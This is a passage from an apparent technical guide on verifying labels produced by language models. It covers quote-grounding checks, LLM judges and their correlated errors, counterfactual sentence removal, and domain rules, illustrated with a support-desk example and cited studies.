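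The method also misses errors in the passages already marked as correct, because it doesn't check them. One query asked when the top professional ice hockey league was founded. A passage marked as correct was about a team founded in 1997, while a hard negative gave the league's actual date, 1917. Relabelling adds the passage with the right date to those marked as correct but leaves the misleading one in place.

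### A weak judge can make the data worse

In *ARHN*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) cleaned the same collection with open models. They first prompted a model to copy an answer from each passage or report that there was none, then had it rank the copied answers. If a negative passage's answer ranked above the original correct passage's, they labeled that passage correct too. If it ranked below, they discarded the passage as ambiguous. Passages without an answer remained negatives.

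With Qwen3-32B as the judge, discarding and relabelling together raised the E5 search model's score from 50.8 to 52.1. Discarding alone raised it to 51.0 and relabelling alone to 51.1. With the smaller Qwen3-8B as the judge, the score was 50.1, lower than without any cleaning.

For each query, the models judged ten negatives. These are the average numbers of negatives they changed, and their agreement with people on 500 pairs:

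| Judge | Relabelled as correct | Discarded | Left as negatives | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.6 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 0.37 |

The smallest model changed seven of the ten negatives, nearly twice as many as the largest. This suggests that a weak filter discards good data, as Choi and colleagues also conclude. But the experiment doesn't separate the harm of discarding good data from the harm of relabelling wrong passages as correct. Training also used seven hard negatives per query, so a shortage of them may have contributed.

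A team can check for this problem before training. If a filter would change most of a dataset, someone should read a sample of the changes, including some that a stronger model would not have made.

### Taking away the decisive sentence

To check whether a label depends on the evidence, the pipeline labels the original text, removes the sentence that should decide the label, and labels the remaining text in a fresh request. If the label stays the same, the model probably did not base it on that sentence.

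Suppose the pipeline sends both of the customer's messages and the model returns "billing". Three changes to the input would test that label:

| Change | Expected label |
|---|---|
| Remove "My card was declined when I renewed" | Cannot tell |
| Replace that sentence with "The app won't load" | Outage |
| Remove "Can someone look?" | Billing |

If the model still returns "billing" after the first change, it may favour billing for vague messages. The second change tests whether it follows new evidence. The third is a control, since removing an unimportant sentence should not change the label. If it does, the model may be unstable on this ticket, and a different label after the first change would mean little.

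Probabilities can show how much a sentence mattered even when the top label doesn't change. If removing the sentence about the declined card lowers the probability of "billing" from 0.90 to 0.55, "billing" is still the top label, but the sentence clearly mattered. A drop from 0.90 to 0.85 suggests that the sentence hardly mattered.

The test needs a "cannot tell" option, or the model might choose billing again by default. It also gives false alarms when a text contains more than one piece of evidence. In "You charged me twice. Please refund the second payment", either sentence is enough for billing, so the label should stay the same when one is removed. Removing all the relevant sentences together avoids this, but someone or something has to find them all.

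A label that changes can still be wrong. A model that mistakes the declined card for an outage would probably also change its label, because it used the sentence but misread it. The test can therefore catch ungrounded labels but miss ordinary misclassification. Each altered version also needs another request, so a team with many tickets may want to run the test only on a sample or before costly actions.

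### Can the model copy the label?

*Humans Hallucinate Too* (Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a text's label is reasonable without changing the text. In its Label-in-a-Haystack method, the prompt includes the text and its existing label as the first worked example, followed by other examples, and then asks the model to label the same text. The model could copy the existing label, so if it writes a different one, the method treats the original as suspect. A team can then discard the example or use the new label.

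A model is more likely to repeat a label that appears in its prompt. The method is therefore likely to reject only labels that are very implausible to the model, and to accept many that the model would not have produced on its own. This leniency is useful here because the study covers emotions and moral judgements, on which people can reasonably disagree.

If the prompt gave "cancellation" as the label for "My card was declined when I renewed", a capable model would probably write "billing" instead. But if it gave "outage" for "It happened again", the model might well copy it, because an outage is a reasonable guess even though nothing in the message indicates one.

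How well the method works also depends on the model. On one emotion dataset, the more capable models usually copied the human labels and rejected random ones, but smaller models copied many of the random labels too. When six of the researchers' colleagues judged a sample, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini agreed with them significantly more than chance, while GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B did not.

Chochlakis and colleagues then trained a smaller model on the corrected labels. When they corrected both the training and test labels, its F1 rose slightly, from 65.2 to 65.3 on one dataset and from 68.9 to 69.2 on another. When they corrected only the training labels, F1 fell to 64.2 and 68.0. The small gain may therefore mean only that the corrections made the test labels easier to predict. Chochlakis and colleagues recommend showing a suspect label to the annotator again instead of always replacing it.

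### Sending confusable cases to experts

Confusing examples don't have to be discarded. Google used them to decide what its experts should label, as Krause and Chang (2025) describe in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*. Their team trains models to detect ads that break its policies, such as clickbait. The process works in rounds:

1. A language model labels a large set of ads as clickbait or benign.
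2. Software groups similar ads within each label and looks for places where the two sets of groups overlap.
3. In each overlap, it finds the most similar pairs with different labels and sends them to experts. If there are too many, it favours pairs that cover more of the data.
4. The team uses some of the experts' labels to train the model and the rest to test it, then starts again with the improved model.

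The support desk could do the same with "Your site won't take my card" and "Your site won't take my login". If the model labelled the first as billing and the second as an outage, an expert would check both. Both labels are right here, but the pair is still a useful training example.

Krause and Chang compared this process with training on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. They used two small Gemini models and two tasks, and measured agreement with experts using Cohen's kappa:

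| Model and task | About 100,000 crowd labels | About 250–450 expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved greatly. The smaller one barely changed, but matching the old result with a few hundred labels would still save a lot of work. The experts agreed with one another at 0.81 and 0.78, and even the better model remained well below that level. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger production models; the reduction in these experiments was roughly 200- to 400-fold.

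The curated examples were more confusable and also better labelled, since the crowd workers' agreement with the experts was only 0.59 and 0.41, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. A test with a few hundred randomly chosen ads labelled by experts would show how much the selection contributed, but the post doesn't report one. Krause and Chang also say that expert agreement above about 0.8 was necessary to beat crowd labels reliably. A support desk whose own staff often disagree about which tickets count as billing may therefore need to agree on definitions first.

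### What a filtered dataset hides

About 40% of Google's curated ads were clickbait, compared with fewer than 1% of ads in real traffic. The higher share is useful for training but can make test results misleading. Suppose a model catches 90% of clickbait and wrongly flags 5% of benign ads. If 40% of the ads are clickbait, 92% of its flags are correct. If 1% are clickbait, only 15% of its flags are correct, because there are far more benign ads for each clickbait ad.

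Filtering out difficult items can also make accuracy look better than it is. Suppose a model labels 1,000 tickets, of which 800 are clear and 200 are hard. If it gets 95% of the clear ones and 60% of the hard ones right, its overall accuracy is 88%. If a filter removes 150 of the hard tickets, accuracy on the rest rises to about 93%, although the model hasn't improved. A team should therefore keep a random sample of unfiltered tickets with gold labels for its final test.

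The discarded items may also be the ones a later model most needs to learn from. When Ke and colleagues grouped results by how much the human annotators agreed, their system beat its unoptimised version by nearly 8 points on items where no label had more than two of the five votes. The rules therefore helped even on difficult items. However, some of these items had two acceptable answers, because a label needed only two votes to count as correct.

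People can disagree for good reasons, even when they have clear instructions. The annotators in that study first labelled a trial set, asked questions and received a revised guideline. Their agreement on whether a text revealed private information about a disease was still only 0.39 afterwards on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two people. A filter that kept only unanimous labels would remove many of these texts and make the task look more settled than it is.

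Label-in-a-Haystack is meant to preserve such differences, and it seems to do so in one respect. On two datasets, it accepted individual annotators' labels at similarly high rates, even when the annotators often disagreed with one another. It rejected majority labels more often, perhaps because voting on several emotions at once can produce a combination that no annotator chose.

But the method was less reliable with slurs that LGBTQ people use about themselves. Models did worse with labels based on the assumption that the writer belonged to the group. A filter with that bias could remove more of the group's own judgements than other people's. Chochlakis and colleagues urge great caution in sensitive uses.

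Two people at the support desk might label the ticket "You charged me twice, so end my plan" differently because it fits both billing and cancellation. Deleting the ticket would make the dataset more consistent but would also remove the evidence that the desk needs a rule for such cases. Keeping both labels, with a note that they conflict, preserves that evidence.

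## How can a label be checked against the text it came from?

If a label comes with a quote, software can check whether the quoted words occur in the source text. A separate check is whether those words support the label. "Please cancel my plan" fails the first check because the customer with the declined card never wrote it. "It happened again" does occur in the text, but it doesn't support the label "outage".

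Barrow, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *SafePassage*, describe a pipeline that checks both. They tested it on Canadian asylum decisions, from which language models extracted dates, places, organisations and judges' names. The models also labelled each hearing as public or private, and as in person or virtual. The pipeline has three steps:

1. **Generate.** The model returns a value and a snippet copied from the document as evidence.
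2. **Align.** Software finds the stretch of the document that best matches the snippet. If the match is too poor, it rejects the value.
3. **Score.** A second model receives the value and the matching stretch of the document, and estimates whether one supports the other.

The second step uses Smith–Waterman alignment, which biologists developed for comparing molecular sequences. It rewards matching characters, penalises mismatches and gaps, and picks the pair of stretches with the best total. If that alignment is *L* characters long and *M* of them match, the score is:

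*s* = *M* / *L*

The pipeline keeps a value if *s* is at least 0.6. In one example, the document had "date(s) of hearing january 17, 2012" and the model copied it as "date of hearing January 17, 2012". The alignment is 35 characters long. The missing "(s)" accounts for three mismatches and the capital J for one, so the score is 31/35, or 0.886.

In the third step, software turns the value into a short statement such as "Hearing Date: 2012-01-17". A natural language inference model then estimates the probability that the statement follows from the matched passage. Alternatively, an LLM judge returns "supports", scored as 1, or "insufficient", scored as 0.

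### Why an exact search rejects good quotes

Even for the best models that Barrow and colleagues tested, an exact search of the source text failed to find 5–10% of the quotes. The models corrected scanning errors such as "o ctober 2007", changed capitals, dropped phrases and sometimes translated a word. Llama 4 Scout miscopied the evidence for 42% of its values.

Newer models copying from cleaner text can do much better. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to answer 222 synthetic clinical questions from four medical guidelines and to support every claim with a verbatim quote. Claude Opus 5's quotes matched the source character for character in 99.5% of cases. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 44.8% of quotes matched exactly, and another 23.9% matched once the software ignored differences in case, symbols and formatting.

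Some searches fail for reasons unrelated to the model. In *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026), an exact search found 90.12% of 5.4 million quotes about plants, aquatic species and exotic pets. Some of the missing quotes came from text that the pipeline had not saved in the database field it searched. Others contained quotation marks, which the database query turned into a different sequence of characters.

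*Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) reports a similar problem with evidence from research papers. When a match required 80% similarity, the software couldn't find 7.7% of the evidence in the papers. Leaving out tables and figures reduced that to 1.4%, whereas lowering the threshold to 70% reduced it only to 6.1%. Most of the apparent hallucinations therefore involved tables and figures, which are hard to convert to plain text. A team should read a sample of its failed quotes before counting them as fabricated.

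It makes sense to remove harmless differences first, then run an exact search, and use a looser match only for labels the search doesn't find. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a strict version. Software converts curly quotation marks and long dashes to plain ones and collapses extra spaces. The quote must then appear in the text as one unbroken span of at least two words and eight characters, which stops a word like "the" from passing as evidence. If no finding passes this and the later checks, the system abstains.

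### What the alignment score lets through

The alignment formula divides by the length of the best-matching stretch, so any part of the quote outside that stretch doesn't affect the score. A fabricated quote could therefore pass if it shares a short phrase with the document.

Suppose each matching character earns one point, and each mismatch or gap costs one. These penalties reproduce the 31/35 in the published example. The table compares the printed formula with one that divides by the length of the quote:

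| Model's quote | Actual text | Matches / alignment length | Matches / quote length |
|---|---|---|---|
| "date of hearing January 17, 2012" | "date(s) of hearing january 17, 2012" | 31/35 = 0.89 | 31/32 = 0.97 |
| "please cancel my plan" | "Is my plan still active?" | 8/8 = 1.00 | 8/21 = 0.38 |
| "I want to cancel my plan" | "I don't want to cancel my plan" | 23/23 = 1.00 | 23/24 = 0.96 |

The printed formula gives the fabricated quote in the second row a perfect score because it counts only "my plan" and the space before it. Dividing by the quote's length brings the score well below 0.6, and the hearing date still passes. Neither version catches the missing "don't".

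Barrow and colleagues do not state their penalties. Milder penalties could produce longer alignments with more mismatches, which would lower the scores. The second row therefore shows a risk in the formula rather than a fault in their software.

Their third step also offers some protection, because the scorer receives the document's words instead of the model's quote. For the second row, it would receive only "my plan", which is no evidence of a cancellation. For the third, it would receive "want to cancel my plan", which looks like good evidence because the "don't" is missing. Sending the scorer the whole sentence would restore that word.

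*OpenNovelty* (2026), which describes a system for judging whether research is new, uses a score that takes the length of both texts into account. The score is 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of matching words and punctuation marks and *T* is the total number in the two texts. A quote must score above 0.6. Without punctuation, "please cancel my plan" and "Is my plan still active" have nine words in total and share two, so the score is 4/9, or 0.44.

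This formula only works if the software compares the quote with a passage of similar length. A perfect ten-word quote compared with a whole 1,000-word document would score 0.02.

When OpenNovelty judges that an earlier paper refutes a claim of novelty, it tries to verify the quote behind that judgement. If it can't, it automatically changes the judgement to "cannot refute". A support desk could similarly change any label with an unverified quote to "cannot tell".

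### Does the quote support the label?

A quote can appear in the text without supporting the label, as two errors from the asylum decisions show. One model labelled a hearing "private" and cited the words "date(s) of hearing". Another gave the location as "Canada" and cited "refugee protection division". The second answer is probably true, since these are Canadian decisions, but the quote doesn't establish it.

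Barrow and colleagues had people annotate 1,500 extracted values and compared several scorers on how well they flagged the unsupported ones. Precision here is the share of flagged values that really were unsupported, and recall is the share of unsupported values that the scorer flagged:

| Scorer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Inference model, no tuning for the task | 0.319 | 0.210 |
| HHEM 2.1, a general hallucination detector | 0.800 | 0.235 |
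| LLM judge (GPT-4.1) | 0.878 | 0.782 |
| Inference model tuned on 500 human labels | 0.950 | 0.724 |
| Inference model tuned on the LLM judge's labels, then on 500 human labels | 0.928 | 0.857 |

Before tuning, the small inference model missed nearly four-fifths of the unsupported values, and about two-thirds of its flags were false alarms. After tuning, it beat the LLM judge. The 500 human labels took about two hours, and the judge supplied roughly 40,000 more.

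At the researchers' prices, scoring a million values would also cost less than a dollar with the tuned model, compared with about $2,000 with the LLM judge. But the tuned model learned from the same kinds of documents and fields it was tested on. A team that adds a new label may need to annotate more examples, whereas an LLM judge may only need a new prompt.

The paper's headline claim that the pipeline removes up to 85% of hallucinations corresponds to the recall of 0.857, which means the pipeline still misses one unsupported value in seven. The precision may not hold for another pipeline because, as with the clickbait ads, it depends on how common the errors are, and the test included output from some weak models. If 5% of values were unsupported instead of 20%, the same error rates would give a precision of about 73% instead of 93%.

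Newer models still often give real quotes that don't fully support their claims. In the clinical test by Zhang and colleagues, 98.0% of Claude Opus 5's claims had a verbatim quote, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of the claims, compared with 75.6% for GPT-5.4. An LLM judged whether the quotes gave full support, and it agreed well with two of the researchers on a sample of 70 claims (Cohen's kappa of 0.86 and 0.81).

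In most of the failures, the quote supported only part of the claim. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quote supported the aspirin and the reason for it but didn't mention 12 weeks.

When the judge searched the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, the share of supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. Many of the claims were therefore sound, but their quotes were too short to show it.

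A label usually makes a smaller claim than a sentence of medical advice, so its quote has less to support. But a check that discards every label with an incomplete quote could still reject many correct labels. Asking for a better quote first may be less wasteful. When Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt to require quotes that supported every point, most models improved, though a gap remained.

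### Searching for evidence the model didn't cite

Another kind of check searches the document again instead of using the model's quote. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, tried this on 97 reports of clinical trials. Three OpenAI models filled in a standard questionnaire about flaws in each trial's design, choosing from fixed answers and explaining each choice.

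For each answer, software searched the report using the question, the answer and the explanation, and retrieved the five best passages. GPT-5 then read them and returned one of four verdicts (supported, contradicted, not found or out of scope) with a quotation.

The models usually agreed with human reviewers once the fixed answers were merged into two groups. Agreement ranged from 78% to 98% across the questionnaire's five areas, although the abstract gives 90% to 98%. But GPT-5 found support for only 60–65% of the answers. GPT-5's overall verdicts on the trials all matched the reviewers', but the rate of support for these verdicts was 37 points lower than the rate of agreement.

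The models didn't necessarily invent the third of their answers that lacked support. The share with support rose substantially as the number of passages went from one to three to five, the most that Liang and colleagues tried, so the search had probably missed some of the evidence. One permitted answer was "no information", and it's hard to see which passage could support that. An overall verdict combines several earlier answers, so a single passage may not contain it.

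The choice of judge also mattered, as GPT-3.5 classed many more answers as out of scope than GPT-5 did. Similarity in meaning between the explanation and the retrieved passages, a measure that needs less computation, barely distinguished supported answers from the rest, with medians of 0.49 and 0.46.

For labels, a second search is most useful when the model's quote fails. If the model gives a bad quote for "billing", the search may still find "My card was declined when I renewed", and the label can stay with that sentence as better evidence.

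### An "expected" fall in hallucinated evidence

Saidi and Almulla (2026), in *R-GCRED*, describe a check for a system that estimates the risk of depression from interviews and social media posts. GPT-4.1 marks possible symptoms in each piece of text and supplies a quote. The system accepts an item only if:

- the symptom was among the candidates retrieved for that text;
- the output uses the permitted values;
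- the quote can be traced to the text;
- the quote supports the symptom.

One of the paper's tables shows the share of hallucinated evidence falling from 7.6% to 1.9% with this check. The discussion presents the fall as a finding, but the table's title describes it as an "expected" analysis, and the paper gives no item counts or annotators for it. Two other tables also have "expected" in their titles.

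The table reports that 92.4% of items were accepted, which is exactly 100% minus the 7.6% hallucination rate. The two would match if the check had rejected every hallucinated item and nothing else, but the table also shows that 1.9% remained. If the percentages refer to the same items, about a quarter of the rejected evidence must have been good. That is possible, but the exact match suggests that the 92.4% was calculated rather than counted.

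The paper also defines the hallucination rate as a share of all the items the model generated. Filtering them afterwards couldn't change that rate, so the 1.9% is presumably the rate among accepted items. Unless Saidi and Almulla publish the counts, the fall is best treated as a projection.

In a separate, better-documented evaluation in the paper, two psychologists and a psychiatrist, one of them a co-author, rated 120 pieces of extracted evidence for grounding in the source text. The average rating was 4.2 out of 5. This suggests that the evidence was usually sound, but it doesn't measure what the check contributed.

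### Asking another model

Many pipelines use an LLM judge to decide whether the text supports a label. In *AI for Monitoring and Classifying Data Used in Research Literature*, Macalaba and Solatorio (2026) of the World Bank built one into a system that finds mentions of datasets in research papers. An earlier model had sometimes paraphrased dataset names instead of copying them. The judge reads each passage with the extracted mentions, marks every mention "keep" or "remove", and gives a reason. The pipeline then trains a smaller model on the mentions that were kept.

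Macalaba and Solatorio say the judge was critical in removing false mentions. The smaller model's precision was at least 0.99 on their test sets, but they also changed its design and training data and didn't test it without the judge, so the results don't isolate the judge's effect. They also prompted the judge to be "forgiving" with vague mentions. Only a test on gold labels can show whether the chosen strictness is right.

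A pipeline can also ask the same question several times. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, work out what this could achieve. If a model labels a ticket correctly with probability *p* and each attempt is independent, the chance that *N* attempts are all wrong is:

(1 − *p*)ᴺ

With *p* = 0.8 and five attempts, this is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. The risk falls exponentially as *N* grows.

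Getting the right label at least once isn't much use unless the pipeline can recognise it. Ten random guesses among billing, outage and cancellation have a 98% chance of including the right one.

That is the judge's job. Suppose it accepts a correct label with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *b*. The chance that an accepted label is wrong is:

(1 − *p*)*b* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

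With *p* = 0.8, *a* = 0.75 and *b* = 0.25, the share of wrong labels falls from 20% to 7.7%. If nine such judges vote and their errors are independent, the majority accepts 95.1% of correct labels and 4.9% of wrong ones, so 1.3% of accepted labels are wrong.

Rautenberg and Schippkus tested their formulas with a small open model on three tasks that required a specific word from a short prompt. The results matched the predictions, but the judge was simulated by software that flipped the correct verdict at random a quarter of the time. The errors were therefore independent by design, so the experiment doesn't show how real judges behave.

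Their guarantee also defines failure narrowly, as the judge accepting nothing, so a judge that approved every answer would never count as failing.

### When the errors are not independent

Even when a single model labels the same text repeatedly, its errors may not be independent. Suppose it labels 80% of a support desk's tickets correctly. If each attempt has an independent 80% chance of being right on every ticket, five attempts will all be wrong on about 0.03% of tickets. But if the model always gets the same 80% of tickets right and the other 20% wrong, five attempts will all be wrong on 20% of tickets, and adding more attempts won't lower that figure.

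Real models fall in between. Rautenberg and Schippkus define *p* for one fixed input, so their formula can hold for a single ticket. Using the average accuracy across all tickets as *p* would be a mistake. If a model reads "It happened again" without the earlier message and takes it for an outage, it may well do so every time.

Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. This is close to asking whether a quote supports a label. The majority view of 100 people was used as the correct answer.

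Kohli measured how strongly each pair of judges' errors were correlated, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that both were wrong on exactly the same items. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about this many independent ones:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

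All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, though less than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02%. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but finding the best judge requires gold labels.

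Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the output made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike and reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.94 votes.

Ambiguous sentences explain part of this, because Kohli deliberately included many that people disagreed about. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. The models are no longer current, and newer ones may make different errors, but those errors would have to be much less alike for the simple calculation to hold.

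*SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns labels for online products, reports similar figures. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still did better than any single judge in that test, so voting can be worthwhile.

The two studies differ on whether to use judges from different developers. In SynthAVE, the average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different developers. To measure this on its own labels, a team can count how often the labelling model and the judge are wrong on the same items. Kohli's estimate stabilised after about 200 items.

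### What a true quote can't show

A quote can be real and seem to support the label even though the model misread the quote. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) deals with such errors in papers written by AI research agents. The agents sometimes report a number that appears in their results but misidentify it, for example by presenting a standard deviation as a mean. Searching for the number alone would not catch this error.

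Two different checks together were very reliable there, but they rejected many correct claims. Claude Opus 5.5 alone accepted 102 claims as traceable to the right result, and 91 of them were. When a strict program that compared exact terms also had to agree, 51 of the 52 accepted claims were right. However, the two checks together accepted only 54% of the claims they should have, compared with 97% for Claude alone. A claim that fails such a check may therefore be unverified rather than wrong.

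A quote also doesn't show what the rest of the document contains. In the account history with the withdrawn cancellation, a scorer that receives only "please cancel my plan" will probably accept it as support for "cancellation", because the quote contains no sign of the later message.

One remedy is to also search for evidence against the label. Before accepting "cancellation", the pipeline could ask a model to read the whole thread and quote anything that withdraws, corrects or comes after the request. The search in the clinical trial study would be poorly suited to this because its query included the model's own answer and explanation, so it favoured passages that resembled them. Searching by date, or with the definitions of the competing labels, would be more likely to find the withdrawal.

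## Which errors can domain rules catch, and which good labels do they reject?

A quote check can miss that a customer later withdrew a cancellation request. A domain rule can catch this by comparing the label with the support desk's account records, which would show the withdrawal. The rule is ordinary code, so running it on every ticket takes very little compute. But it only catches errors that its author anticipated, and it can discard correct labels.

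Most domain rules are of five kinds:

| Kind of rule | Example for the support desk | Error it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted values and ranges | A refund request must be between $0 and $500 | "$4,990" for a payment of $49.90 |
| Required or forbidden phrases | "Outage" needs words such as "down", "load" or "log in" | "Outage" for "It happened again" |
| Consistency between fields | "Cannot tell" must come with an empty quote | An abstention with evidence attached |
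| Agreement with existing records | "Failed payment" needs a failed payment on the account | A payment problem the model made up |
| Plausible sequence in time | A cancellation can't predate the plan | A date from an older plan |

Other fields use similar rules. For invoices, *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes checks that the line items add up to the subtotal and that the invoice date comes before the due date. *The ICGC ARGO data dictionary for standardizing global cancer clinical data* describes a system that compares drug names with a reference list and blocks any treatment entered after a patient's recorded death.

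A label can pass every domain rule and still be wrong. *Electronic Health Record Data Quality and Performance Assessments*, a review of research on medical records, distinguishes correctness from plausibility, which means that a value could be true given the other values. For example, if a model swaps the prices of two items on an invoice, the prices still add up to the total.

Automatic repairs have the same weakness. In *Automated abstraction of clinical parameters of multiple myeloma from real-world clinical notes*, a model looked for a date near each label, and software replaced impossible dates with the date of the note. The note's date is always plausible but can be wrong, since a note written in March may describe a transplant in January.

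### A rule for cancellations

The support desk could use this rule for its most consequential label:

> Accept "cancellation" only if the customer asks to end the plan in the current thread, or the account shows a cancellation request from the last 30 days that the customer has not withdrawn. Otherwise, change the label to "cannot tell".

To apply the first condition, software could look for "cancel", "end" or "close" near "plan" or "account". It has to search the customer's messages, because the model's fabricated quote would satisfy the rule. Even then, the results would be mixed:

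| Customer's message | Model's label | Correct label | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My card was declined when I renewed" | Cancellation | Billing | Rightly rejected |
| "Please don't cancel my plan, I've paid now" | Cancellation | Billing | Wrongly accepted |
| "I won't be staying with you after March" | Cancellation | Cancellation | Wrongly rejected |
| "It happened again. Can someone look?" | Outage | Cannot tell | Not checked |

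Adding "don't" to the forbidden words would fix the second row, but it would also reject "I don't use this any more, so please cancel my plan".

### Phrase rules on 919,783 medical notes

Mahbub, Dams and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Validation Framework for Trustworthy Large-scale Clinical Information Extraction*, used phrase rules on a very large scale. They looked for diagnoses of substance use disorder in 919,783 notes on 178,467 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read each note and extracted any diagnosis in 11 substance categories. It returned some text for 622,551 of the roughly 10.1 million combinations of note and category. The researchers then checked these positive extractions in five stages:

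1. **Phrase rules.** Each extraction had to contain at least one inclusion phrase, such as "disorder", "abuse", "severe" (shortened to "sev") or the name of a substance. It could not contain any exclusion phrase, such as "history", "denies", "rule out", "treat" or "quit".
2. **Grounding.** Software compared the meaning of each remaining extraction with every stretch of the same length in the note. It removed the extraction if the best similarity score was below 0.65.
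3. **LLM judge.** A larger model, gpt-oss-20b, checked extractions for which the patient's visit had no matching diagnosis code.
4. **Expert review.** A clinical psychologist reviewed 100 of the notes that had gone to the judge.
5. **Later care.** The researchers tested whether the extracted diagnoses predicted which patients would go to specialist addiction services over the next three months.

The first two stages removed 14.59% of the positive extractions. Adding up the published counts shows that the phrase rules did most of this:

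| Substance | Positive extractions | Removed by rules | Removed by grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 categories | 622,551 | 81,368 (13.1%) | 9,457 (1.5%) |
| Alcohol | 261,037 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| Nicotine | 87,046 | 18.9% | 1.1% |
| Opioids | 63,123 | 22.4% | 1.7% |
| Amphetamines | 40,992 | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| Inhalants | 1,332 | 25.1% | 31.9% |

The grounding stage flagged few labels, but these included some of the clearest hallucinations. Some notes contained little more than "consult completed" or "see admission note", yet the model had generated diagnoses for every substance. This inflated the share for rare categories such as inhalants. The rules ran first, so they may have removed other invented diagnoses before the grounding stage could count them.

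Many of the extractions that the rules removed probably came from real text in the note that didn't describe a current diagnosis, such as a family history or advice to drink less. They were errors for this task, even though a search of the note would have found the extracted words.

### Valid diagnoses that the phrase list may remove

The exclusion phrases are broad. "Treat" removes "discussed alcohol treatment", which is not a diagnosis, but it also removes the diagnosis "opioid use disorder, severe, in treatment". "Alcohol use disorder in remission, last drink two years ago" contains the inclusion phrase "remiss" and three exclusion phrases ("drink", "years" and "ago").

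Shortened entries such as "remiss" and "addict" suggest that the software also matches parts of words. If so, "ago" would exclude any diagnosis that mentions an opioid agonist, a standard type of treatment for opioid addiction, and "uses" would exclude "abuses alcohol", even though "abuse" is on the inclusion list.

This might partly explain why opioids lost 22% of their extractions and amphetamines only 6%. Doctors often treat opioid addiction with medication, so they may mention a treatment or a dose next to the diagnosis, and "mg" is an exclusion phrase too. But the model may also have extracted ordinary painkiller prescriptions, which the rules should remove. The counts don't show which explanation is right.

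Mahbub and colleagues use the number of removed extractions as an estimate of how many were spurious, but they did not count how many were correct. An expert could estimate this by reviewing a small random sample of the 81,368 extractions the rules removed. If 20 out of 200 were valid diagnoses, the estimate would be that 10% of the removals, or about 8,100, were mistakes. Given sampling error, the plausible range would be roughly 6% to 14%.

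The researchers chose strict rules because they considered a false diagnosis more harmful than a missed one. When the model misses a diagnosis, the patient's existing codes stay as they are, and a doctor can still add the diagnosis later. A false diagnosis could spread through the medical record, lead to inappropriate treatment and expose the patient to stigma.

That is a good reason to be cautious about changing a medical record. It is a weaker reason when the purpose is to find patients whom the codes missed, which was one reason for reading the notes. Mahbub and colleagues point out that doctors sometimes avoid coding these disorders because of stigma. If a patient has no code and a rule wrongly rejects the model's label, the patient is still missed.

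### How good were the remaining diagnoses?

The judge checked extractions from 80,006 notes, and the model's F1 was 0.80, with partial credit for shared words. The reference answer was the extraction itself if the judge approved it, and the judge's correction otherwise. The F1 therefore measures agreement with another model, and only for cases where the first model had extracted something.

The expert review suggests that the judge's assessments slightly overstated performance. On the 100 reviewed notes, F1 was 0.82 against the judge and 0.78 against the expert. The two agreed on 87.7% of the extractions that had no matching codes. Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement and works better than Cohen's kappa when most answers are the same, was 0.80.

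The F1 against the judge was 0.77 under exact matching, so roughly a quarter of the extractions in this uncertain group still differed from the judge's version after the first two stages. Many errors came from template text or a patient's own account of the past. A phrase rule can't catch these if the extracted words are just "alcohol use disorder", because the evidence against the diagnosis is elsewhere in the note.

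The test of later care used AUC, the probability that a prediction model ranks a random patient who went to specialist care above one who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing. The AUC was 0.76 with diagnosis codes, 0.80 with the extracted text and 0.84 with both.

The extracted text clearly contained useful information. But the prediction model received the codes only as yes-or-no values for each category, while it received the extractions as weighted words, which could include severity or remission. Some of the gain may therefore come from this extra detail. The researchers also didn't repeat the test with the unfiltered extractions, so we can't tell from it whether the rules helped.

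### A hard rule that relies on the model

Microsoft's *Teaching a Vision Model to See Like a Human Annotator* (2026) describes a pipeline that labels images for a searchable catalogue. When the production team tells the model that a scene has three characters but only one is in the picture, the model tends to report all three. The prompt therefore asks GPT-4.1 to mark whether each character and prop is visible.

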